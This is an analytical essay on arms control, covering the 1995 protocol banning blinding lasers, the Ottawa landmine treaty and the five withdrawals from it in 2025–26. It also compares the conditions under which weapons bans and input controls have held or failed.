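Article 1 bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision". The words "specifically designed" came from the American delegation. The French took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", and the British would have preferred "primarily". If the word had meant "exclusively", a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by giving the weapon a second function, such as damaging gunsights. At the ICRC's urging, the delegates wrote that the ban applies whether blinding is the weapon's only combat function or one of several.

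"Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye, or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. It excludes soldiers looking through binoculars or telescopic sights, although they are in more danger. When a beam is wide enough to fill the lens, binoculars with 50 mm lenses collect about 50 times as much light as a fully open pupil, which is about 7 mm across. Doswald-Beck estimates that the lasers then in development could permanently blind a person looking with the naked eye at several hundred metres to a kilometre, and a person using optics at several kilometres.

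Article 2 obliges governments to take "all feasible precautions" to avoid causing permanent blindness whenever they use lasers, including training their troops. Most delegations would have accepted a plain ban on blinding as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States objected that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face a war crimes charge. Germany answered that governments should worry more about victims of blinding than about potential war criminals, but the final wording places the duty on governments.

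Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, including the use of lasers against optical equipment. This last exemption is the protocol's most serious weakness. A laser that burns out a camera does not harm an operator watching a screen, but a laser aimed at binoculars passes through them and blinds the person without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck and Peters argue that such an injury is deliberate, so Article 3 cannot excuse it. Arkin reads the text as protecting only the naked eye, a dispute the drafters could have prevented by naming binoculars.

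Article 4 defines permanent blindness as irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, with vision worse than 20/200. A person with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet away to see what others can see from 200 feet. An eye specialist told the delegates that this scale measures blur, while a laser destroys part of the retina, but some delegations still wanted a number. Because the test uses both eyes, a soldier who lost one eye would not be permanently blind under the definition.

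Members of the protocol may not transfer blinding lasers to anyone. Austria pressed for this rule, arguing that a member might otherwise hand the weapon to a state outside the protocol. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that such a ban would need verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate. The conference also dropped, for lack of time, a proposal that members should consult one another about suspected breaches. The protocol therefore has no inspectors and no complaints procedure of its own.

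| Laser or action | Position under the protocol |
|---|---|
| A dazzler, which causes temporary glare | Legal, unless its designers also meant it to blind permanently |
| A rangefinder or bomb-guiding laser that blinds someone by accident | Legal, if the army took feasible precautions |
| A laser aimed at a camera or electronic sight | Legal |
| A laser aimed at a person who is using binoculars | Disputed |
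| A high-energy laser that burns drones or missiles | Legal, with the same precautions |
| Building or storing a blinding laser | Legal |
| Giving or selling a blinding laser to anyone | Forbidden |
| Using a blinding laser in war | Forbidden |

A laser that dazzles at long range can do permanent damage closer up, so the line between a dazzler and a blinding weapon depends partly on distance. American troops in Iraq used green dazzlers to warn drivers at checkpoints, and some accidentally injured fellow soldiers' eyes.

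On 1 November 1995, less than three weeks after the vote in Vienna, a US Army lawyer wrote that the delegates had meant to ban only mass blinding and that blinding an individual soldier was still lawful. After two members of Congress protested, Perry rejected this reading in May 1996. He added that the Pentagon did not intend to pay for weapons it could not use.

### Why armies have left the weapon alone

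In *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 paper that offers the protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch wrote that nobody had ever produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict, not even states outside the protocol. The claim about production is too strong, since Norinco had a laser on sale in 1995 and the United States took prototypes of two laser weapons to the Gulf War in 1991, though its troops did not fire them. The claim about use is more plausible, although a laser injury can be hard to trace to a particular weapon.

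Blinding lasers had limited value in battle, and armies could do without them. They need a clear line of sight, smoke or dust weakens the beam, and a soldier who fires one may not be able to tell whether it has hit. American military studies had still called laser weapons highly effective, and the US Army wanted thousands. But a commander who wants to stop an enemy from aiming can also dazzle him, destroy his electronic sight or shoot him, and the protocol allows all of these. By contrast, generals in 1915 had no promising way out of the trenches other than gas, and submarines lost their main advantage if they warned ships before attacking.

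The armies with the best equipment also had the most to lose from blinding lasers, because their soldiers were constantly looking through optical sights. The US Marine Corps warned that Marines who pointed binoculars at the enemy risked permanent blindness. The ICRC expected the lasers to cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and its experts thought that rich countries would be the only ones to have them for 20 or 30 years at most. Governments therefore had a reason to give up the weapon in advance, since they could expect rivals and terrorists to get it if they kept it.

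It also helped that the ban arrived before any army had issued blinding lasers to its troops in large numbers, so no branch of the armed forces depended on them. By contrast, Britain's air force had built much of its strategy around bombers by 1939. But governments also had to believe that blinding lasers were close to being used. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol, but many ministries still thought the weapon was far off. The Chinese and American weapons changed that view over the following months, and the conference met in September, while armies could still easily give the weapon up.

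Defining the banned lasers by their purpose made the ban easier to accept, because armies could keep all their other lasers. It also avoided the error of 1899, when governments defined the banned weapon by how it delivered the gas. Changing a blinding laser's casing or power does not make it legal. The weakness of this rule is that a government can claim another purpose for its weapon, as the United States did when it said that its laser rifle was for use against gunsights.

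Revulsion at deliberate blinding won support for the campaign for the ban, and Perry's officials mentioned it too. But armies kept using gas for the rest of the First World War despite the horror it caused, so revulsion probably works best when a weapon is also easy to give up.

The treaty talks clearly had an effect before the treaty existed. Perry changed American policy three weeks before the conference, and the Pentagon cancelled its laser rifle while delegates in Vienna were settling the text. Doswald-Beck also reports signs that Norinco withdrew its laser from the market. She and Peters, who was a consultant to Human Rights Watch, worked for organisations that had campaigned for the ban, but the American cancellation is on the public record.

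It is harder to judge how much the protocol has done since then. Human Rights Watch suggests that stigma may have restrained even states outside it, but those states may also have decided that the weapon was not worth having. The rule has not faced the test that the ban on gas faced in 1915, when a government at war believed the weapon might bring victory. The protocol probably did more to stop production than to restrain soldiers, who never received the lasers.

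### Lasers at sea and against drones

Most of the recent incidents have happened outside war and involved ships or aircraft. In February 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded members of a Filipino crew with a green laser. In July 2025 Germany accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at a German surveillance aircraft over the Red Sea. That November Britain said that the Russian ship *Yantar* had directed lasers at its pilots off Scotland. China and Russia denied wrongdoing, and neither Germany nor Britain reported a lasting injury.

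It would be hard to show that any of these beams broke the protocol. They might have come from a rangefinder, a dazzler or a more dangerous weapon, and a pilot cannot tell what a laser was designed to do. Even an injury may not prove a violation. In 1997 a Canadian helicopter pilot and an American naval officer reported eye damage after flying near a Russian merchant ship off the Pacific coast. A Pentagon inquiry found that the American's injury was consistent with a laser but could not establish where the beam came from.

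Rules of conduct fit these encounters better. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to use lasers in peacetime in ways that might harm the other side's personnel or equipment. Peters counts four incidents between Soviet ships and American aircraft that autumn, before the agreement took effect in January 1990. One of them damaged a crew member's sight.

The ban does not cover high-energy lasers, because they are designed to burn metal and plastic. Israel's defence ministry gave its army the first operational Iron Beam, a laser that shoots down rockets and drones, in December 2025, and China and the United States have developed similar weapons. Most of these lasers produce infrared light at a wavelength near 1,000 nanometres, which people cannot see but which the eye still focuses onto the retina. Light reflected from a drone could therefore injure the eyes of a soldier,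 pilot or civilian who never noticed the beam. Article 2 requires the army that fires such a laser to guard against this.

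## What does the landmine ban show about prohibitions made without the main military powers?

The Vienna conference that banned blinding lasers in October 1995 reached no agreement on landmines. Few soldiers had ever held a blinding laser, but armies stored more than 250 million antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or pulls a tripwire. The mines cost a few dollars each, can stay dangerous for decades and injure farmers and children as readily as soldiers.

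Governments that wanted to abolish antipersonnel mines wrote the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, without those that didn't. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined. No member left for a quarter of a century, but five left between December 2025 and February 2026.

### Leaving the consensus talks

The landmine talks resumed in Geneva and ended in May 1996 with limits instead of a ban. Armies could keep using antipersonnel mines if a metal detector could find them. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves after a set time, and soldiers who laid long-lived mines by hand had to fence and mark the minefield. Governments could delay complying with some of these rules for nine years. The talks worked by consensus, so any government that wanted to keep its mines could block a stricter text.

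In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a meeting in Ottawa of 50 governments that favoured a ban, with 24 more as observers. He closed it by inviting them to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty, according to Global Rift's newsletter article *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The negotiators worked outside the UN's consensus rules, a route that some campaigners now propose for autonomous weapons. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a network of charities and activists, worked alongside the diplomats and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997.

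Austria drafted the treaty, and governments settled the text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote when they could not all agree. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay, permission to keep the antipersonnel mines it packed with antitank mines, and a right to leave the treaty even in wartime. The other governments refused, and President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would not sign.

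The voting rule therefore led to a ban without exceptions, but also to the United States, the largest military power, staying out. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999.

### What members give up and who checks

The treaty bans using, making, storing or transferring antipersonnel mines, even in wartime. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, though other members can grant more time for clearance. Countries cannot join with reservations. The treaty does not cover mines that a vehicle sets off, or charges that a soldier fires by remote control.

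Members may keep a small number of mines to train deminers. According to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), 62 members do, and Bangladesh and Finland each kept more than 12,000 mines.

Each member must report every year on its stocks, its minefields, the mines it keeps for training and what it has done with its old mine factories. In a typical year many members, mostly countries with nothing to declare, fail to file. A member that suspects another can ask for an explanation through the UN Secretary-General, and a majority of members can vote to send a fact-finding mission, though they never sent one in the treaty's first 25 years.

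The campaign for the ban does most of the checking, and its researchers have published the annual *Landmine Monitor* since 1999. Although they advocate the ban, they have been willing to accuse members of violations, including members with wide sympathy abroad. Looking for evidence of use suits landmines because an ordinary workshop can make them and inspectors would struggle to find a hidden stock, whereas mines on the ground leave victims and fragments and can be photographed.

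Such evidence often shows that someone laid mines without showing who did. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, also a treaty member, of laying new mines on their disputed border. Cambodia denied it, and the 2026 edition of the *Monitor* still treated the use of mines there as unconfirmed, according to The National.

### Fewer mines, but not fewer victims

By 2025, 94 members had finished destroying their stocks, which totaled more than 55 million mines. Most of the others had none to destroy, but Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines of 2008 and 2010 and still hold mines. More than 50 countries had once produced antipersonnel mines, and the 2025 edition listed 12 that still did or had not ruled it out. Only four of these, India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea, appeared to be actively producing or developing them. Global Rift reports that 99 countries had minefields in 1999 and 57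 in 2024.

| Landmine Monitor's count | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the treaty | 166 | 162 |
| States outside it | 31 | 35 |
| Listed producers outside it | 12 | 15 |
| People killed or injured in the previous year | 6,279 | 6,929 |
| Civilians among those whose status was known | 90% | 84% |

The 2026 figures come from reports on the new edition by Human Rights Watch, The National and Boursorama.

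Recorded casualties fell below 3,500 in 2013, climbed past 7,000 in 2020, dropped to about 4,700 in 2022 and have risen every year since. These totals are a poor measure of the treaty's success because they include victims of unexploded shells and bombs, which it does not cover, and of improvised mines made by armed groups. The treaty's definition covers improvised mines that a person sets off, but armed groups cannot join the treaty. Improvised mines killed or injured 1,530 people in 2025, more than any other type of device, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026).

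Casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024 to 1,540, the most since 2011. This is more worrying for the ban than the broader figure.

Casualties are also concentrated in countries that have not joined the treaty. Two of them, Myanmar with 1,891 casualties and Syria with 1,602, accounted for half of the world total in 2025. Casualties in Syria rose by more than half as refugees returned to land mined during the civil war. In Myanmar, the army has laid mines every year since the *Monitor* began, and the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the militias fighting it also use them widely.

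### Did outsiders change their conduct?

Supporters of the treaty argue that it stigmatized mines even among governments that never signed. The political scientist Richard Price explained in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) how this could happen. Campaigners linked mines to older rules against weapons that strike soldiers and civilians alike, and they shifted the burden of proof from those who wanted a ban to the armies that wanted to keep mines. On this view, governments outside the treaty show that the stigma affects them when they make excuses, limit their own use or stop selling mines.

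The United States is the best evidence for Price's argument. It last used antipersonnel mines on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War and stopped making them in the 1990s. In 2014 President Barack Obama promised to follow the treaty's main rules everywhere except Korea. The United States also became the largest national donor to mine clearance and related work, until it cut foreign aid in 2025 (Arab News' *Landmine casualties swell amid ban challenges* (2025)). When it sent Ukraine antipersonnel mines in late 2024, American officials stressed that the mines relied on batteries that would run down within weeks, and that Ukraine had promised to keep them away from populated areas. Those assurances suggest that the government still cared about the stigma.

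But the treaty did not cause all of this. Congress banned American exports of the mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, and after 1991 the United States never needed mines to stop a ground attack. Its policy has also changed with its presidents. Donald Trump dropped Obama's limits in 2020, Joe Biden restored them in 2022 and then approved the shipments to Ukraine, and Trump removed the limits again in 2025.

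Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the *Monitor*'s finding that American forces may have dropped antivehicle mines in or near populated areas of Iran in March 2026. The treaty does not cover antivehicle mines, but researchers identified the dispenser as the Gator system, which normally scatters antipersonnel mines along with them. The *Monitor* lists the United States only as a possible user.

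Other countries outside the treaty showed less restraint. India laid about two million mines along its border with Pakistan during the crisis of 2001 and 2002. Russia used mines in Chechnya and has used them on a huge scale in Ukraine. The stigma seems to have mainly reduced sales and discouraged use by governments that did not need the weapon. It did not stop countries outside the treaty that expected to fight on the ground near their own borders.

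### Five members leave

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland announced two weeks later that it also planned to leave. The treaty allows a member to leave six months after it notifies the UN and explains its reasons. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

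All five cited the threat from Russia. Poland's government argued that obeying humanitarian limits while Russia ignored them created a dangerous imbalance, according to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*.

The main military argument came from Ukraine's experience. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, deputy head of the Polish parliament's defence committee, said that Ukrainians had used almost three million antipersonnel mines at the start of the 2022 invasion and that these had significantly delayed the Russians. She added that if war came, the only question was whether the mines on Polish soil would be Russian or also Polish.

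The figure of three million is hard to believe, because it would be almost as many as the 3.3 million old mines that Ukraine had failed to destroy, and the 2025 *Monitor* described the scale of Ukrainian use as unclear. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International complained that during Poland's withdrawal from the treaty nobody had presented data showing that antipersonnel mines had stopped Russian troops. Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* (2026), which reports his remarks, also cites military experts who say that a whole series of defensive barriers stopped the troops instead.

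Russia's minefields are better evidence that mines still matter, since they did much to slow Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. But they combined antivehicle mines, which the treaty permits, with antipersonnel mines, which stopped Ukrainian soldiers from clearing a path on foot. The useful question for Poland or Finland is how much antipersonnel mines would add to a defence that already had antivehicle mines, artillery and drones, and neither government has published a study that answers it.

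Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and production could start by the end of 2026. That is more than 20 mines for every metre of its border with Russia and Belarus, which is about 650 km long. Polish officials have also said they might export mines to allies. Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028, about as many as it destroyed after joining the ban in 2012. Lithuania has discussed production with Poland and Ukraine, and Latvia reportedly wants to use EU funds to buy mines. Estonia's defence minister said in March 2025 that his country had no plans to produce, store or use them.

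Opponents warn that the mines will injure the people they are meant to defend, and *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026) raises both the risk to civilians and the damage to humanitarian law. The governments can reply that they would map and fence their minefields, and that a Russian occupation would be worse for civilians than a marked strip along the border. That defence is reasonable for mines that soldiers lay by hand in peacetime. It is weaker for the drone-laid mines that Poland also wants, because troops who scatter mines during a battle seldom know exactly where each one lands.

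### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member that is at war when its six-month notice period ends remains bound by the treaty until the war is over. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree to withdraw in June 2025, but the following month Ukraine instead notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty. Ukraine's foreign ministry argues that Russia's mass use of mines since 2022 has given it "an asymmetric advantage".

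Canada, the UN and legal experts answer that the treaty has no provision for suspension. General treaty law does let a state suspend an agreement in some cases, for example after another party has seriously broken it or when conditions have changed in a way nobody foresaw. But Russia cannot have broken a treaty it never joined, and the drafters foresaw war, because they wrote a rule about leaving during one. That rule would have no purpose if a member at war could suspend its obligations. At Oslo, the United States had asked for a wartime exit that would have covered Ukraine's situation, but the other governments turned it down.

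In December 2025 the members' annual meeting concluded that Ukraine must still obey the treaty, according to TASS's *Kiev produces, uses prohibited mines in breach of its commitments* (2026). TASS is a Russian state agency, and its report omits Russia's own mines, which the same edition of the *Monitor* covers at far greater length. But its account of Ukraine's conduct agrees with other reports of the findings. Ukrainian forces have dropped antipersonnel mines from drones, and a volunteer network called DrukArmy has been mass-producing 3D-printed mines since at least June 2025. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) also calls Ukraine's use of mines a grave breach.

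The treaty's members have not punished Ukraine, and the treaty provides for no sanctions. Ukraine received a third of all international funding for mine clearance and related work in 2024. Cutting that funding would mostly have hurt civilians who live among Russian mines.

### Lithuania and cluster munitions

The demining charity MAG (2026) notes that the Mine Ban Treaty inspired the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Norway and other governments negotiated that convention outside the consensus talks, and members signed it in 2008. Lithuania left on 6 March 2025, the first member to do so. It said that Russia used the weapon and that Lithuania might need it, the same reason its neighbours would soon give for leaving the mine ban. Twelve days later the four defence ministers made their recommendation on mines. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland had never joined the cluster convention. Yusupov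 (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, reports that new threats of buying and spreading cluster munitions arose in 2026.

### A threat, or an enemy outside the treaty?

The withdrawals could mean that no ban on a useful weapon survives a serious threat, or only that a ban fails when the enemy has not accepted it. The five withdrawals don't show which explanation is right, because in each case the threat came from Russia, which has not joined the ban.

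Pairs of rivals that both joined the treaty offer some support for the view that the enemy's membership matters. Greece and Turkey, which have come close to war several times, completed their ratification on the same day in September 2003. Ecuador and Peru fought a border war in 1995 and joined a few years later. All four are still members, although none has since faced a likely invasion by its rival. Thailand and Cambodia did fight in 2025, and both have stayed in the treaty. But Thailand has accused Cambodia of laying mines on the border, so a rival's signature may not keep its mines away.

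Finland and Poland joined the treaty in 2012, when Russia was already outside it, and each then destroyed about a million mines. Their view changed after Russia invaded Ukraine, so Russia's absence does not explain the timing of their decisions to withdraw. Russian membership might not have reassured them either. Poland also plans to fortify its border with Belarus, which belongs to the treaty, because Russian troops used Belarus to attack Ukraine in 2022.

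Some threatened countries have stayed in the treaty or joined it. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed, though its border is short and lies in the Arctic, far from most of its people. Lebanon joined in 2026, in the middle of a conflict, while Israel and Syria remained outside. Lebanon probably gave up less by joining than Poland would have by staying, because its main problem with mines is the ones others have left on its land.

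The treaty's exit rule probably hastened the departures. A member cannot lawfully leave once it is under attack, so a government that thinks it may one day need mines has a reason to leave while still at peace. The rule was supposed to hold members to the ban during war, when the ban mattered most, but it did not stop Ukraine.

The five governments nevertheless followed the procedure they had agreed to. They announced that they would withdraw, gave reasons and waited six months, so other governments could see the change coming and argue against it. The Soviet Union, by contrast, stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly violated it.

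Of the 167 states that have joined the landmine ban treaty, 162 remain members. Most of them have no neighbour likely to invade, so their continued membership is weak evidence of whether the ban could restrain an army that wanted mines. But their membership means that they will not sell mines, and that armed forces in most of the world have no stocks to use if a war begins unexpectedly.

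## Which conditions separate the regimes that lasted from those that failed?

Finland and Norway both border Russia and both joined the landmine ban, but Finland left in January 2026 and Norway stayed. Researchers have compared agreements going back to the Middle Ages to learn why some last and others fail. Lawyers and military analysts have mostly asked how badly armies want the weapon, while political scientists have asked whether rivals can check on each other without revealing too much.

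### How badly armies want the weapon

Scharre and Lamberth sort the causes of success into desirability and feasibility. Desirability is the balance between a weapon's military value and its horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and danger to political stability. Feasibility depends on whether governments can agree on a clear line, obey it, check that others obey it, and bring in the countries that matter. They give military value the most weight. Almost every government has renounced gas, but nine keep nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible. They attribute the difference to the unique political power that nuclear weapons give their owners.

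In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, the law professor Sean Watts (2015) finds that governments resist limits on weapons that can win a war outright or reach enemies that nothing else can reach. Incendiary weapons such as flamethrowers cause terrible burns, but they reach soldiers inside bunkers, and armies may still use them against enemy troops. In 1899 governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Aeroplanes were flying by the time the ban was renewed in 1907, and France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the renewal. Armies give up a weapon more readily when their doctors can't treat the wounds, as with fragments that don't show up on an X-ray.

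Watts also finds that rulers have often tried to ban weapons that threatened their own position and nearly always failed. A church council condemned the crossbow, which allowed a foot soldier to kill a mounted knight, in 1139, but armies kept using it. Weapons that armies already have in large numbers are hard to ban too, though campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions succeeded after several decades.

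Military value is much easier to judge in hindsight. Watts counts gas and germs as weapons of doubtful value, but commanders in 1915 hoped that gas would win the war, and the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people to work on germ weapons. If we infer that a weapon had little value because armies gave it up, no case can disprove the claim that armies give up only such weapons. What officers thought of a weapon before the ban is better evidence of its value.

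### How much an inspector would see

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should be able to agree on limits that save both money and leave both as safe as before. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that they seldom do because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to help an attacker. Fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a government could dispel it by letting inspectors go anywhere.

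In their model one state might secretly arm while another watches it. The deal holds only if cheating doesn't pay. Leaving out the discount on future gains, that requires:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher notices one that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save from the deal, G is what the weapon is worth to the cheater, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, since the deal ends whether the programme is caught or succeeds.

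Suppose that λ is 10%, S is 5 and k is 0.2, in any unit of value. If the weapon is worth 5 to the cheater, the deal holds without monitoring. If it is worth 20, the watcher must have a 29% chance of noticing the programme, and if it is worth 40, a 73% chance. This helps to explain why a ban on blinding lasers can survive without inspectors while a ban on nuclear weapons cannot.

Monitoring can deter cheating, but it may also show the watching state where the other is weak, which may make it prefer to attack. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the other state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

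Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq after 1991. UN inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which concealed his weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also guarded him. The CIA, which was supporting plots against him, had put its own people on inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996.

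Some investigators concluded after the war that Saddam had obstructed the inspectors to keep Iran guessing. He may have had both motives, but almost all the visits Iraq blocked were to sites connected with his personal security, which fits Coe and Vaynman's account better.

Between the world wars, the main naval powers limited their battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dock. They never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Those limits would have needed inspectors, and Britain didn't want France to learn of the "bareness of the cupboard", as the minister in charge of the navy called its depleted stocks of war material.

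Careful design can reduce how much inspections reveal. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. It later asked for access to only one missile plant, with a sensor to show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how other missiles worked. The two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

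Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that inspection is hardest to accept when a technology has two problems. Its military and civilian versions look alike, so inspectors have to look closely, and armies and industries use it everywhere, so looking closely exposes a great deal else. They classified 24 technologies and found almost no agreements on those with both problems, such as drones, cyber weapons and, since about 1970, spacecraft. The one exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 and failed each time, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

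Nuclear technology has only the first of these problems. Enrichment for power stations looks like enrichment for bombs, but nuclear plants are isolated from the rest of a country's defences, so inspectors learn little about its army. In 1967 West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from its nuclear plants, but it raised no other security risk in private talks with American officials.

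The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited their long-range missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit changes in the rockets. Missiles had moved into underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites, which made the two easier to tell apart. American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962 but couldn't distinguish the space programme from the military one, so sharper pictures alone would probably not have been enough.

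Neither study covers politics in much depth. Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear plants to each other after civilian governments replaced military ones, although the technology had not changed. According to the New Books Network, Jane Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty caused by a change of leaders or unrest at home can make arms control possible.

### What input controls need

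These theories and the histories of the regimes suggest six conditions under which input controls work.

1. Nobody can make the weapon without the input. Every nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. By contrast, Syria lost most of its ingredients for sarin and went on attacking with chlorine. Missile makers need engines and guidance systems, but India showed that they can learn to build their own.

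2. Someone can count it. Inspectors can count fuel assemblies, though measurement errors hide small thefts from plants that process tonnes. Counting is of little use for bacteria, which multiply, or for designs like those A. Q. Khan took home from the Netherlands.

3. The suppliers are few, and they cooperate. Missile controls hurt Argentina, which depended on German and Italian companies, more than Iran, which could buy from North Korea. Cooperation can also break down later. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia blocked updates to the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a supplier regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its members decide by consensus, so one of them can keep new technology off the lists.

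4. Inspectors can check civilian users at a tolerable cost. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium with a ban on turning them into bombs. The plants that produce the material are large, few and slow. Engineers could build the bomb itself quickly at any of many military bases, so inspectors would have to search them all.

5. States that go without the weapon get something in return. The IAEA helps its members with nuclear power, but reassurance may be worth more. West German officials recognised that inspections would show Moscow they were not building a bomb, which would give it less reason to attack. Technical help can also backfire, as Canada's help to India did.

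6. Someone responds to violations. Governments have done this badly. North Korea got its bomb, and the chemical treaty's members only suspended Syria's vote and some other rights. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. That is too sweeping, since the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 over a Russian missile. But no member of the chemical treaty has ever requested a challenge inspection, which is the kind of reluctance that sceptics describe.

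### What use prohibitions need

Prohibitions rely less on inspectors and more on what armies want and expect of each other. Five conditions seem to matter.

1. Armies don't need the weapon or can replace it. Armies could do without blinding lasers, but they kept incendiaries because they had no good substitute in a bunker. A landmine's value depends on the owner's border.

2. The line is simple. Scharre and Lamberth find that agreements with one clear dividing line hold up better, as "no gas" did in the Second World War. The laser protocol's test of design purpose is less simple.

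3. Others can see violations. This condition has the weakest support. Researchers can photograph a mine in the ground, yet Ukraine went on laying them. Laser injuries are hard to trace, yet no army is known to have used a blinding laser in war. Visibility probably matters only when an army is tempted to break the rule and fears the response.

4. Rivals keep the rule and could answer a breach in kind. In the Second World War this protected armies that had gas of their own, but not China's. Poland left the landmine ban with a hostile neighbour that had never joined.

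5. People regard the weapon as illegitimate. Stigma builds up over time, and Lamberth and Scharre trace the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons back to ancient rules against poison. But horror at nuclear weapons has not led their owners to give them up, so stigma seems to decide only close cases.

Watts's work suggests a sixth condition, that the ban should come before armies depend on the weapon. Early timing helped the ban on lasers. But the 1899 rules on gas and balloons also came early and failed, so banning a weapon early is not enough if armies later want it.

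### The five regimes rated

The table rates the regimes on these conditions and then on the four measures of success. The chemical treaty has ratings on both lists because it is a hybrid. The ratings are judgements, and a reasonable person could move several of them up or down a step.

| | Nuclear safeguards | Missile regime | Chemical treaty | Blinding lasers | Landmines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
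| **Input controls** | | | | | |
| Essential input | High: no bomb without it | Medium: buyers learn to make parts | Low: chlorine is a substitute | – | – |
| Countable | Medium: errors grow in large plants | Medium: rockets yes, know-how no | Medium: tonnes yes, grams no | – | – |
| Few suppliers | Medium: exporters cooperate, but Khan got round them | Low: Iran and North Korea sell | Low: industry is worldwide | – | – |
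| Inspectable civilian use | High: few plants, few other secrets | Low: no inspectors | Medium: secrets protected, visits rare | – | – |
| Gains for abstainers | Medium: reassurance, but the five kept their bombs | Low: refused buyers get little | High: trade, and rivals disarm | – | – |
| Response to breaches | Medium: sanctions on Iran, but North Korea got the bomb | Medium: mainly American sanctions | Low: Syria lost its vote | – | – |
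| **Use prohibitions** | | | | | |
| Dispensable weapon | – | – | Medium: weak against protected troops | High: armies can dazzle or shoot | Medium: wanted on threatened borders |
| Simple line | – | – | High: no gas in war, even tear gas | Medium: depends on design purpose | High: no mines that a person sets off |
| Visible breaches | – | – | Medium: culprits disputed | Low: beams hard to trace | Medium: culprits disputed |
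| Reciprocity | – | – | Medium: Russia and America disarmed, but Syria faced no reply in kind | Untested: no known attack | Low: Russia never joined |
| Stigma | – | – | High: accused states deny using gas | Medium: strong in 1995, little tested since | Medium: fewer sales, continued use |
| **Success** | | | | | |
| Fewer states have the weapon | High: nine, not Kennedy's 15 or 20 | Medium: Argentina stopped, Iran did not | High: declared stocks destroyed | High: no army known to have issued it | Medium: 55 million destroyed, major powers kept theirs |
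| Restraint in war | Not covered | Not covered | Medium: Syria used gas | Untested: no known use | Low: Ukraine laid mines under attack |
| Lasting | High: one exit since 1968 | Medium: still running, but looser | High: no member has left | High: in force since 1998 | Medium: five exits in 2025–26 |
| Key states inside | Medium: India, Israel and Pakistan outside | Low: China, Iran and North Korea outside | High: only four states outside | High: China, Russia and America inside | Low: China, India, Russia and America outside |

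The nuclear regime does better than the missile regime on four of the six input conditions and equally well on the other two. It has also been more successful at limiting its weapon, but part of that success came from American protection of allies such as Japan and West Germany, and none of the six conditions covers that protection.

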